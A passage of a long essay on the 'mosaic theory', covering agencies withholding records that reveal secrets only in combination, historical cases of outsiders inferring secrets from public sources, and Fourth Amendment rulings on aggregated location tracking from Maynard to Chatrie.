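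Even so, officials count the harm of the whole picture that an adversary might assemble, but they tend to count the public's benefit one record at a time. The public can also learn more from records by combining them. The Deportation Data Project compiles immigration enforcement records obtained through public records requests. Hausman, who speaks for the project, told the Pulitzer Center that its datasets can show whether arrests that look indiscriminate on the news are outliers, "and they're not". No single arrest record could establish that. If an agency may consider the harm a record could do in combination with others, it should consider the public benefit in the same way.

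The government's strongest premise is that agencies judge the risk of disclosure better than courts do. If the danger comes from combining pieces of information, someone who doesn't know the other pieces cannot see it, and some of those pieces may themselves be secret. A judge sees one dispute at a time. Intelligence officials know something about what adversaries already have, and they will be responsible if a release causes harm. In *Sims* the Supreme Court added that informants "close up like a clam" when they fear exposure, so even a small chance of a court ordering disclosure could deter future CIA sources. Keith Anderson defended similar deference to law enforcement in a law review note after the D.C. Circuit's detainee ruling.

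Schulhofer answers that officials have expertise but also bureaucratic reasons to prefer secrecy, and that courts routinely bring in experts on subjects judges don't know. He thinks judges are better than security officials at weighing openness against its costs. The ruling on the CIA's public-source information shows another weakness in the case for deference. The CIA won that case because its own reviewers might overlook a dangerous clue. An agency contradicts itself if it asks judges to trust its experts to see the whole picture but also asks for secrecy because those experts might miss it.

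Judges have also tested a mosaic claim when national security was not at stake. In 1982 a trial court let the Navy withhold the total quantities of prescription drugs it had supplied to Congress's physician. According to the Justice Department's summary, someone who knew what each drug was for might learn about the patients' care, even without their names. The appeals court did not accept this reasoning the following year, because the privacy exemption requires more than the mere possibility of a threat.

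### Pozen's objection and the proposed remedies

Suppose a journalist sues for the Arctic laboratory's battery notice. If the journalist shows that the notice reveals nothing by itself, the laboratory can answer that no single piece of a mosaic does. If no other public record seems to fit with the notice, the laboratory can say that an adversary may have a private one. If a similar notice leaked last year and nothing happened, the laboratory can say that the adversary may still be waiting for the last piece. Pozen calls such claims unfalsifiable because the journalist could not plausibly obtain any evidence that would refute them.

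The same answers would justify withholding the visitor log, the harbour schedule and the canteen menu, so the argument has no clear limit. It also conflicts with the text of the Act. Congress told agencies to separate the harmless parts of a record and release them, but under the mosaic argument a part can be dangerous precisely because it looks harmless. Officials who can always make this claim, and seldom have to prove it, will be tempted to make it too often. They might do so out of simple caution, since a leak can end a career and an unnecessary refusal almost never does.

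Pozen found that agencies began to use the mosaic argument more aggressively after the September 2001 attacks. For years before that, the law on it had barely changed and few people had noticed it. In an interview published a decade after the attacks, Davis, a scholar of government secrecy, told Defense Media Network that a range of agencies were increasingly using the argument to resist records requests.

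Pozen advises judges to examine such claims more closely than precedent requires. A judge who did so could ask the agency which adversary it has in mind, what kind of information that adversary probably has already, and what the disputed record would let the adversary conclude. The agency could answer in private if necessary. These questions would not make the claim fully testable, but they would help the judge distinguish a case like *Halkin*, where the government had an answer to the last question, from one in which officials can only say that the record might reveal something.

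Jaffer is more cautious and says he does not propose to settle the controversy. But his comparison of the theory's different uses suggests that officials who rely on it to withhold records should also have to accept its account of what combined data can reveal when that account counts against their own surveillance.

### How closely judges look

Under the prevailing standard, an agency's explanation is sufficient if it appears "logical" or "plausible". A mosaic claim easily meets that standard because almost any fact could plausibly matter to someone.

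Perlin (2020), in *Defense and Deference*, tested whether the quality of the government's explanation affects the outcome of Exemption 1 cases. Earlier researchers had modelled other predictors, such as whether the judge inspected the records in private, but had not assessed the government's submissions. Perlin graded the sworn statements and Vaughn indexes, then analysed whether the grades predicted the results. Quality had no statistically significant effect on who won, and the courts in the study upheld the government's claim 76.2% of the time even when its submission was substandard.

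A badly explained secret can still be a real one, so this does not mean that three-quarters of the secrets were bogus. The study also covers Exemption 1 claims in general, so it cannot show whether judges treat mosaic claims more or less strictly than others. And it could have missed a small effect. But the law puts the burden of proof on the agency, so the agency should not usually win with a poor explanation.

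A judge who doesn't read the withheld records can miss embarrassing mistakes. In 1981 the *Washington Post* asked for records of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Tehran, and the dispute grew to 2,000 documents and 14,000 pages. Seven years into the lawsuit, a court-appointed expert reviewed a sample and raised doubts. The Defense Department then reviewed the records again and released many of them, including the text of an Associated Press news report that its submissions had never identified as one.

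Perlin's proposed remedy is to require the government to report how probable the feared harm is. For mosaic claims, this would at least force officials to distinguish a one-in-three chance from a one-in-a-million chance, both of which can pass as plausible. A single estimate would still be hard to check.

Requesters have also tried to find out how agencies use the theory. *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019) concerned a request for FBI records about the bureau's thinking on mosaic theory and its possible use in handling requests. The FBI had drawn up a preliminary list of relevant files, then decided that some were irrelevant and that others no longer existed. The D.C. Circuit held that the FBI had not adequately explained how it reached either conclusion, and sent part of the case back to the trial court. The ruling did not address the merits of the mosaic argument. However, the same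 court had deferred to the government in *Halkin* and the detainee case, and here it insisted on a proper explanation of how an agency had searched its files.

Canadian judges have required more from the government on the security question itself. Two Federal Court judgments from 2007 arose under the Canada Evidence Act, under which a judge decides whether disclosure would injure national security, defence or international relations, and then weighs the public interest in disclosure against that in secrecy. In *Khawaja*, a terrorism prosecution, the government wanted to keep parts of its documents from the defence. Justice Richard Mosley agreed that a court should not assess the damage from each item in isolation. But he held that the mosaic effect alone would usually not justify withholding an apparently innocuous item, and that the government must give a further reason for keeping that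 particular item secret.

Justice Simon Noël took the same approach in the *Arar* case. It concerned passages the government wanted to keep out of a public inquiry's report on Maher Arar, a Canadian whom the United States had sent to Syria, where interrogators tortured him. Noël allowed the release of some passages and kept others secret. The contrast with the American cases is partly procedural, since neither Canadian case was a records request and Canadian judges also give weight to officials' views on injury. Still, Mosley's rule requires very little, because the government can satisfy it by explaining what the particular item would add, as the NSA did in *Halkin*.

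### Records requests and AI

In spring 2026 a graduate thesis raised the possibility that AI will strengthen the mosaic argument. Melanie Simmons, a statistician at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, argues that officials designed records law for paper, and that AI can now combine bulk releases of digital data to reveal things nobody meant to disclose. According to the school's summary of *Leaving the FOIA Window Open*, sophisticated requesters are using lawsuits and very large requests to reconstruct sensitive law enforcement databases. The Act makes this easier by letting them conceal their purpose. Simmons recommends that agencies assess the risks of aggregation and inference, and use AI to look for them before releasing data.

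The mechanism is plausible, but the published accounts of the thesis contain little evidence of how often it works. The school's summary and a news report by Seldon, *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks*, describe no experiment in which a model reconstructed a protected database and give no count of requesters who have done so. Experiments with public sources are better evidence of how often it works. Simmons also works for an agency that outside groups study by combining released records. The technique that worries the agency also lets the Deportation Data Project check official accounts, so a rule against releasing data that people could combine would block both uses.

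Agencies and requesters can both use AI. Almost a fifth of federal agencies reported using AI or machine learning to process requests, according to OGIS (2025), the office that reviews agencies' compliance with the Act. Baron and Wilczek (2026), in *FOIA's Future*, speculate that AI agents could greatly improve the experience of making a request over the coming decades. If such agents also make it easier to find and combine records, the premise that adversaries combine what they collect will hold for more adversaries and more kinds of records. But adversaries with better tools will also need fewer records to infer a secret. They will be able to infer some secrets from what is already public, and withholding another record will not protect those secrets.

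AI could also make mosaic claims easier to check. In a secure system, the Arctic laboratory could give a model every relevant public record it can find and ask what the laboratory is building, then add the battery notice and ask again. If the answers hardly changed over many trials, the notice would probably add little to what the public records reveal, and the judge would have some evidence of this besides the laboratory's opinion. The laboratory could still object that a real adversary has private information that the model lacks, but it would then have to tell the judge, at least in private, what sort of information that might be.

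## How much outsiders have worked out from public sources

Officials who withhold a record on mosaic grounds are predicting what an adversary could do with it. Courts have mostly accepted these predictions without asking whether anyone has ever done anything similar. A few people have, and their results bear on whether adversaries can combine public material into a secret and how much one more record would help them. The evidence comes from an experiment at a weapons laboratory, a survey of government maps and data, a lawsuit, a wartime letter and a medical hypothesis.

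### The Nth Country Experiment

In spring 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, to design one without using any secrets. Four countries had tested a nuclear weapon by then, and officials wanted to know how hard it would be for the next, or "Nth", country. Robert Selden joined them in 1965 and Pipkorn left the next year, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified records.

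None of the three physicists had any training in weapons work. They could read anything unclassified, and could ask laboratory staff to run calculations or experiments that relied only on published techniques. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) describes the precautions against leaks. The physicists worked apart from their colleagues and communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". Staff answered requests but never volunteered information, even when they could see the physicists going the wrong way.

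The physicists submitted their final design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, almost half of it spent on the final report and other documentation. That is far below the Manhattan Project's guideline of 15 person-years, but the experiment's rules excluded engineering and the production of nuclear material. A Livermore appendix estimated that a plant to produce the material would cost about $60 million, plus some $10 million a year to run.

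The result was hard to judge because nobody was going to build the weapon. The physicists had to produce a "credible" design with a "militarily significant" yield, but nobody gave them a figure for either. In April 1967 the laboratory staged a hypothetical test, and staff told the physicists how the device would have performed. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the laboratory's reports on the project, said the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. Frank also told officials at briefings in 1968 that the experiment had succeeded.

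Two Livermore reviewers were less impressed. In a critique quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), they reported that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with the physicists' numbers and called confidence in the expected yield "unwarranted". The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), found no sign in the laboratory's 1967 summary that anyone except the physicists expected the design to work as planned.

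These judgements can be reconciled, because a design can be sound even if its designers had poor grounds for being sure of it. Frank's verdict concerns the design, while the reviewers' sharpest criticism concerns the designers' confidence in it. Whether that confidence was justified would matter a great deal to a government that planned to rely on the weapon untested. Censors still black out the calculations, so outsiders cannot settle how good the design was. The experiment is strong evidence that capable physicists could get most of the way to a working design from published work, but weaker evidence that they could have known when they had one.

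Most of that progress came from reasoning. The published literature contained a great deal of physics but, as far as anyone has disclosed, no weapon design to copy. Dobson and colleagues wrote that coming up with the right questions was a major part of the problem. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have succeeded, since these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs and the laboratory had picked them for their ability to work independently. Unlike the wartime scientists, they also already knew that a bomb was possible. They were close to the expert reader whom Quist told officials to assume.

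The physicists may not have worked entirely from public information. They recorded "possible security leak[s]", both at the laboratory and in print, but the government has withheld the details. It has also withheld the titles of all the unclassified publications they consulted. Wellerstein told Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes* that such heavy redaction "feels rather silly", given that the experiment suggested secrecy would not stop a country with three physicists. But a reading list chosen by people who had finished the job would spare their successors many wrong turns. Even Quist would let officials classify this sort of compilation, because choosing what to include takes expertise.

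### What one more dataset adds

Livermore's result concerns a whole library, so it doesn't help an official decide whether to release one more document. Federal agencies faced many decisions of that kind after September 2001, when they began removing maps and other geographical data from their websites in case terrorists used them. Two agencies that produce such data asked the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, how much of it was sensitive.

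In *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004) first considered what an attacker would need to know to choose a target and plan an attack. They searched more than 5,000 federal websites, found 465 programmes and offices that published geographical data, and selected the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to describe critical sites. For comparison, they sampled more than 300 sources outside the federal government, including companies, universities and local authorities.

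At most 37 of the 629 datasets (under 6%) looked potentially useful to an attacker. At most six (under 1%) were both useful and unavailable elsewhere, and agencies had stopped publishing those since the attacks. The researchers found no dataset that an attacker would need. They had picked the datasets that looked most sensitive, so the shares for all federal geographical data would presumably be lower.

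The drop from 6% to 1% is the effect of asking about marginal contribution. If V(S) stands for how much a reader can work out from a set of sources S, then

marginal contribution of X = V(S with X) − V(S without X).

In one case study, RAND compared a federal map showing an offshore platform with other sources, and found the same platform on a commercial nautical chart and a county map. The federal map would have been useful to an attacker, but taking it down would have changed little. RAND turned this reasoning into three questions for officials to ask in order. They should ask whether the information is useful to an attacker, whether it is unique, and whether the security gained by restricting it outweighs the harm to other users.

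RAND did not examine new information that someone might create by combining sources, because of limited time and the terms of the commission. This is a large gap for anyone interested in the mosaic effect, since the study's figures describe datasets considered one at a time. No attacker, or researcher playing one, tried to plan anything with the datasets, so "useful" is the team's own judgement.

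Asking the questions in order can also fail when records are more useful together than separately. The Arctic laboratory's battery notice is useless on its own, so an official might clear it at the first question and never ask what it adds to the visitor log. RAND acknowledged that an attacker could combine pieces into something more valuable than they appear separately, and advised officials to consider how someone might use each piece.

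Uniqueness has the opposite problem. Suppose the harbour authority and a ship-tracking website both publish the sailing date of the laboratory's ship, and the date is worth 10 to an adversary however many copies there are. While both copies are public, each has a marginal contribution of 10 − 10 = 0, so each publisher can truthfully reply that removing its copy would achieve nothing. Removing both would deprive the adversary of the full 10, but only if the publishers act together. An official who considers one record at a time will miss both this problem and the reverse flaw in Quist's arithmetic.

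### *The Progressive* and the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, tried to publish an article in *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, explaining how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used no classified sources. He had read the public literature, interviewed scientists and toured weapons plants. In February an editor asked the Department of Energy to check the article's accuracy. Officials replied that a significant portion was secret and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

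The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, under which "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons are Restricted Data unless officials have removed them from that category. Such information is "born secret" without any official having to classify it, even if a private citizen thinks of it at home. This is also why Livermore's physicists needed security clearances to read their own work. Ordinary classification is narrower. In a brief that the New York Law Journal quotes, the government argued that the secrets would remain secret even if they were Morland's "original work product". FAS calls the policy constitutionally questionable and says it was last applied to privately generated information in 2001.

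The government also made a mosaic argument, claiming the power to censor facts already in the public domain if they threatened immediate and irreparable harm once "drawn together, synthesized and collated." That contradicted a 1958 statement about compilations by the Atomic Energy Commission, whose weapons work the Department of Energy had inherited.

Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March, barring the magazine from publishing while the case continued. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), he relied mainly on a finding that the article contained vital concepts absent from the public literature. The article also contained facts from "scattered public sources", but Warren gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to recognise the relevant ones and ask the right questions. He cited as a precedent the physicist G. I. Taylor's calculation of the power of the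 first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

One of Warren's reasons was weak. He doubted that the information was easy to obtain, because only five countries had a hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first American one. But he had already accepted that building one takes a large industry and a team of resourceful scientists, which would explain the small number even if the design were in every encyclopedia. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, had the opposite doubt and, according to *The H-Bomb Case*, told officials he was "incredulous" that someone with Morland's limited background could so readily uncover perhaps the country's most important secret.

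In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction after learning that two government reports, declassified by mistake, had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. Both sides agreed that one of them revealed the concepts at issue. Warren refused, holding that a mistaken release did not put the reports in the public domain. He said he could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had read them, and he dismissed recent press articles as speculation that touched on the key ideas only vaguely.

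The legal reasoning here is tidy but does not establish how much a publication adds to what an adversary knows. That depends on which documents the adversary can read, whatever their legal status. Morland's article would have added little if a foreign agent had already copied the library's reports, but it might have added a lot if none had. Warren could not tell which was the case, and he resolved the doubt in the government's favour because he thought a mistaken ruling against it might lead to "thermonuclear annihilation".

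Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator to identify published sources that revealed the secret. The department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. Then Charles Hansen, a private citizen, explained the secret in a letter to another senator, which a newspaper also published. The government dropped the case before the appeals court could rule, the court vacated the injunction, and the article appeared in November. As a result, no higher court has decided whether "born secret" is compatible with the First Amendment, or whether the government can censor a combination of public facts.

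The episode is a messier test of what outsiders can do than Livermore's. Morland did not work in isolation or have a written record of every exchange, and people who worked on weapons may have told him more than they meant to. Hansen's letter is hardly an independent replication, since it came after months of argument about which parts of Morland's article mattered. But Morland's result is less open to doubt than most amateur research, because government officials vouched for it under oath. By suing, they confirmed to foreign readers that he was broadly right, which he could not have done himself.

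### Papers that stopped appearing

Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred from a lack of published research that the Americans were secretly working on an atomic bomb. Two years earlier he had helped to discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside trigger. While serving as an air force lieutenant, he visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded to the discovery. He found no response. American and British journals had almost nothing on nuclear fission, and the field's leading researchers had stopped publishing. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. David Holloway tells the story in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994).

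He was right about the silence, as physicists in the United States had begun holding back their papers in 1940. Bernstein recounts in *Secrets* that Glenn Seaborg's group sent two letters to the *Physical Review* about the newly discovered element plutonium, but the details stayed unpublished until after the war.

A single missing paper is almost no evidence of a secret project, because scientists fall ill or change subject, but many missing papers together can be strong evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that ten researchers each had an even chance of publishing nothing on fission in a given year for ordinary reasons. If those reasons were independent, all ten would publish nothing in the same year about once in a thousand years (0.5^10 = 1/1,024). If all ten had joined a secret project, it would be almost certain. But in wartime the reasons were not independent, because radar and other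 military work also took physicists away from their own research. To rule out that explanation, a reader would need to know the field well enough to notice whether papers on fission had dwindled while those on neighbouring subjects had not.

How much the letter achieved is uncertain. Soviet spies in Britain had already obtained reports on a possible bomb in autumn 1941, and the Soviet government did not approve renewed work on uranium until September 1942. The episode is good evidence that an expert can learn from a gap in public sources, but it does little to show that this inference made much difference.

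Following the advice to withhold sensitive records can draw attention to them. If the Arctic laboratory has posted its battery orders every month for years and stops in June, the missing notice may attract more attention than another order for forty packs. If officials remove datasets after an attack, anyone with an old copy can see which ones worried the officials. A laboratory can avoid this by withholding a whole category of records from the beginning, but that also keeps many harmless records from the public.

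### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Public facts can go unconnected for reasons other than secrecy. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986) that science contains conclusions nobody has drawn because the relevant findings are in separate literatures. If one group of researchers shows that A affects B, another shows that B matters in C, and neither reads the other's work, nobody may ask whether A affects C.

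Swanson's example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten in the cold and cut off circulation. One set of medical articles reported that fish oil (A) makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump, and affects how blood vessels react (B). Another set reported that patients with Raynaud's (C) tended to have abnormally viscous blood, platelets that clumped easily and vessels that constricted too readily. The two sets rarely cited each other. Swanson, who had trained as a physicist, combined their findings and suggested that fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's.

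The suggestion could have been wrong. Thick blood might accompany the syndrome without contributing to it, or fish oil might change it too little to matter. Three years later, Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah published a controlled trial with 32 patients, who took capsules of either fish oil or olive oil without knowing which. The researchers exposed their hands to cold before and during treatment. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which is not caused by another disease, cold no longer brought on an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. The result is encouraging for Swanson's method, although the trial was small and fish oil did not become a standard treatment.

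A success like this is little evidence of how often the method works. If A is linked to 100 Bs, and each B to 100 Cs, there are up to 10,000 chains, and most won't reveal anything useful. Swanson and the neuroscientist Neil Smalheiser later wrote software to find terms that two literatures share, but a person still had to decide which links were worth pursuing.

Swanson also argued that nobody can verify that a search has found everything relevant. A federal official who must check a planned release against everything already public could therefore search diligently and still miss the article that completes the chain of inference.

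### Sources, expertise and labour

Withholding a record works best when an adversary is held back mainly by lack of access to sources, which was not so in most of these cases. Livermore's physicists had plenty to read, and their result depended on their expertise. Flyorov needed little labour and no secret source, but only a fission specialist would have known which papers were missing. The articles Swanson used were all in medical libraries, but connecting them took someone willing to read across two fields, with enough judgement to pick a plausible link.

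Sources mattered more to Morland, who needed to interview people and visit plants as well as use a library. His persistence seems to have counted for more than formal training. Sources were also decisive in RAND's survey, but mainly because so many of them overlapped that secrecy was pointless.

Except for the survey, these cases all involve people who succeeded. Nobody has counted the physicists who noticed the same gap in the journals and thought nothing of it, or the writers who spent a year on the hydrogen bomb and got it wrong. The cases therefore show that outsiders can assemble secrets from public material, but not how often they do. To measure that, researchers would have to give many readers the same sources and vary one item at a time, which was hardly practical before language models could serve as the readers.

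## When many observations of one person become a search

Anyone on the street can see who drives past, so a person's movements are public in the same limited sense as the records that outsiders have pieced together to uncover secrets. Since 2010, American judges have disagreed about whether police conduct a search when they collect enough observations of a person's movements, even if no single observation is a search. The view that they do is called the mosaic theory of the Fourth Amendment.

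The Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches and seizures. It does not restrict police conduct that is neither a search nor a seizure, so the police can act without a warrant or any reason to suspect the person. A search usually requires a warrant, which a judge may issue only for probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The warrant must describe what the officers may search.

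In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court held that federal agents conducted a search when they recorded a man's calls from a public phone booth, although they never entered the booth. Since then, courts have treated police conduct as a search if it intrudes on a "reasonable expectation of privacy", meaning one that society accepts as reasonable. Physically intruding on someone's property to get information is also a search.

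The Court then limited *Katz* in ways that left people unprotected from most tracking. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers followed a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin with the help of a hidden radio beeper. The Court found no search, because a driver on public roads shows everyone where the car is going. Under the third-party doctrine, people also generally lose their expectation of privacy in information they hand to a business. The Court applied this doctrine to cheques and deposit slips in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in 1979.

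Judges also examined investigations one step at a time. Orin Kerr, a law professor who became the mosaic theory's leading critic, calls this the sequential approach. *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2012) gives the example of an officer who moves a stereo to see its serial number and then writes the number down. A court decides separately whether each act was a search. If no step was a search, then neither was the investigation, however much the officer learned. Judge Sentelle defended this approach with the sum of zeros mentioned earlier.

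### From a car to a whole city

Antoine Jones owned a nightclub in Washington, D.C., and the police suspected him of running a cocaine ring. They obtained a warrant to install a GPS tracker on his wife's Jeep in D.C. within ten days. They installed it on the eleventh day, in Maryland, so prosecutors had to argue that no warrant was necessary. For 28 days, the tracker reported the Jeep's position every seven seconds while it was moving, producing over 2,000 pages of data.

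The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Maynard* (2010) held that this was a search. The government argued that Jones had exposed his movements to the public, since officers could lawfully have followed him everywhere. Judge Douglas Ginsburg answered that the test is what a reasonable person expects others to do in practice, and that the chance of a stranger observing a whole month of someone's movements is "essentially nil".

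Ginsburg then considered whether a month of journeys was public simply because each journey was. He thought it was not, because a month of journeys reveals what a person does repeatedly, what they never do, and which activities go together. One trip to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but if she visits a baby supply shop a few weeks later, the two trips together suggest that she is pregnant. The prosecutors had relied on the same effect when they told the jury to look for a pattern in Jones's short meetings that it would see "over and over again".

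Ginsburg relied on a 1989 Freedom of Information Act case in which the Supreme Court let the FBI withhold summaries of people's criminal records, even though each conviction was already in a public court file. That case establishes that a person can have a privacy interest in a compilation, but it interpreted a statute about releasing records, so it does not establish that police need a warrant to make one. The full D.C. Circuit (2010) declined to rehear the tracking case. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, joined Sentelle's dissent and separately suggested that attaching the tracker might itself have been a search.

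The Supreme Court took up that suggestion in *United States v. Jones* (2012). All nine justices agreed that the police had conducted a search, but the majority relied on the physical intrusion on the car and did not rule on the mosaic theory. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, would have relied on the length of the tracking. He wrote that, for most offences, people expect that the police will not record a car's every movement for weeks, and that in the past the police could not have. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed about long-term tracking, and added that even short-term tracking can expose a person's political, religious and sexual associations. Five justices therefore seemed open to some form of the theory. According to a news report that Kerr cites, the FBI switched off 3,000 tracking devices after the decision.

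Alito's version differs somewhat from Ginsburg's because it considers what people expect of the police rather than what strangers are likely to see. If month-long tracking became routine police work, Alito's test would seem to protect people less, even though a month of movements would reveal just as much. Alito also left room for longer tracking in "extraordinary" cases, so whether tracking counted as a search could depend on the crime.

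*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended this reasoning to mobile phones. Police investigating robberies had obtained records of the cell towers that Timothy Carpenter's phone connected to. The records gave an average of 101 locations a day, each accurate to an area of between one-eighth and four square miles. The Court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". It refused to apply the third-party doctrine, because people can hardly avoid carrying a phone and a phone creates these records automatically. It also worried that police could look back at anyone's past without having decided in advance whom to follow. The Court held that obtaining seven days of records was a search and left open whether a shorter period would be.

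Three years later, *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) applied *Carpenter* to surveillance of a whole city. A contractor's planes photographed most of Baltimore during the day so analysts could trace people and vehicles to and from crime scenes. Each person was only a dot in the pictures. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states, held by a narrow majority that using the pictures was a search. People return to the same homes, so the police could work out who a dot was from where it began and ended the day, especially with help from street cameras. The dissenters emphasised that the planes did not fly at night and so could not follow anyone continuously from one day to the next.

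### Kerr's objections

On the day of the *Maynard* ruling, Kerr named the theory in a Volokh Conspiracy blog post, *D.C. Circuit Introduces “Mosaic Theory” Of Fourth Amendment*. Two years later he urged courts to reject it. He accepts that courts should adjust the law when technology gives the police new powers, but he thinks judges cannot apply this theory coherently.

One problem is that neither Ginsburg nor Alito said how many days are too many. *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (Kerr, 2026), submitted to the Supreme Court, pointed out that police facing a seven-day limit could take records for six days and 23 hours, then do the same again. A court could add the two periods together, but it would then have to decide how long police must wait before the count starts again.

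Courts would also have to decide which data count. Besides tracking the Jeep, investigators watched Jones in person, put a camera at the door of his nightclub and collected four months of his phone's location records. The camera covered only one doorway, but combined with the tracker's data, its footage might show whom Jones had just met. A court that counts only the tracker ignores much of what the police could work out. If it counts everything, it needs a way to compare an hour of video with a day of tracking.

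Grouping raises a similar problem. Suppose federal agents and city police each watch the same person for two weeks without telling each other. If the two periods count separately, agencies can avoid the limit by dividing the work. If they count together, an officer could break the law because of surveillance they knew nothing about.

The remedy is also unclear. Courts often exclude evidence that police found through an unlawful search. If tracking becomes a search on the tenth day, and the police found the drug house on the third, a court could exclude that discovery only by treating lawful tracking as unlawful in hindsight. If it excludes only what came after the tenth day, the police keep most of the observations that made up the mosaic. Courts would also need to decide whether a passenger who appears in only two days of a month's data can object.

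Kerr's best objection is that the invasiveness of a new fact "always depends on what else we know". This is the problem of marginal contribution again. A visit to an office building reveals little to an officer who knows nothing about the visitor, but a lot to one who has read the visitor's messages about a divorce. A limit measured in days doesn't account for this difference, and a test that did would require a judge to reconstruct everything the police knew when they obtained each record.

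Defenders of the theory reply that a line can be worth drawing even if it is hard to place. Just Security's article on bulk data collection argues that courts should still decide what monitoring people can reasonably expect. The Supreme Court has set arbitrary limits before. In *Maryland v. Shatzer* (2010), it ruled that if a suspect asks for a lawyer and then leaves custody, police may try to question the suspect again after 14 days. This answers Kerr's point about restarting the count, but not his questions about which data to include. Legislators could answer some of those, and *Making the Most of US v Jones in a Surveillance Society* (Slobogin, 2012) offers a model statute for putting the theory into practice.

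The computer scientist Steven Bellovin and colleagues, including the law professor Renée Hutchins, used research on machine learning to look for a scientific basis for the limit. Bellovin explains in *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014) that they asked whether there is a point at which a mosaic forms, and where it is. Their approach could replace a judge's intuition with a measurement of how accurately software predicts facts about a person as it gets more data. But judges would still have to decide how much accuracy is too much. Better software would also reach any chosen level sooner, so the permitted period would keep shrinking and police officers would find the limit hard to follow.

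A series of acts can be unlawful even when each act might be innocent on its own. Ginsburg cited a New York court that found a photographer's "endless snooping" on Jacqueline Onassis to be an invasion of privacy. But that court was judging one man's conduct after the fact, while police need to know in advance whether to get a warrant. After *Carpenter*, some lower courts accepted the mosaic theory and others rejected it. Tokson examined this split using a database of every available decision that cited the case.

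David Gray and Danielle Citron sympathize with the theory, which they describe in *A Shattered Looking Glass* as privacy in quantities of information. In a companion article, they proposed avoiding the counting problem by regulating technologies capable of broad and indiscriminate surveillance, regardless of how much information the police collect in a given case. Kerr's alternative also avoids counting. He wrote in 2012 that if judges must extend the Fourth Amendment, they should rule that certain steps are always searches, as the Court did in *Katz*.

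### Two hours of location data

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, but the robber had seemed to be talking on a phone as he approached. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to provide data on phones that were in a particular area at a particular time. Google had such data from Location History, a service that more than 500 million people had turned on. The service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on.

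The police drew a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the credit union. Google gave them an hour of anonymised records for the 19 users inside it. The police then picked nine of these users and received two hours of their movements, including those outside the circle. Finally, they obtained the names of three, including Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the police had carried out a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, reasoned that everything that had troubled the Court in *Carpenter* applied at least as strongly to Location History. Location History typically recorded 720 positions a day, and its users consulted it as a private journal of where they had been.

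The government mainly argued that two hours is too short to reveal much. Kagan answered that a single visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer can be private, and that police can target such places with a geofence. They could also find out who attended a gun show or a political rally.

Kagan also answered more broadly that the Fourth Amendment applies whatever "the quality or quantity of information" the police obtain. An officer who opens someone's front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. The agents in *Katz* conducted a search by recording just 18 minutes of conversation. The government had conceded that tracking someone into a home for two hours would "probably" be a search, but pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied that whether something is a search cannot depend on what it finds, since officers do not know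 that beforehand.

She thought this approach made even more sense for Location History, because officials can select the hours they want from an "all-encompassing database". The government's power comes from being able to look up anyone's movements at any time. Requesting only two hours does little to limit that power when the police already know which two hours they need.

In footnote 9, Kagan asked whether a search would begin after two hours, six hours, a day or six days if the Court allowed a short period without a warrant. If the limit were six hours, an officer might request the data from 6 a.m. to noon, then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. If federal and state officers were both investigating, they might be entitled to twice as much. Kerr raised the same questions about duration and grouping. Both he and Kagan quoted an earlier ruling's warning against rules that keep judges "guessing for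 years".

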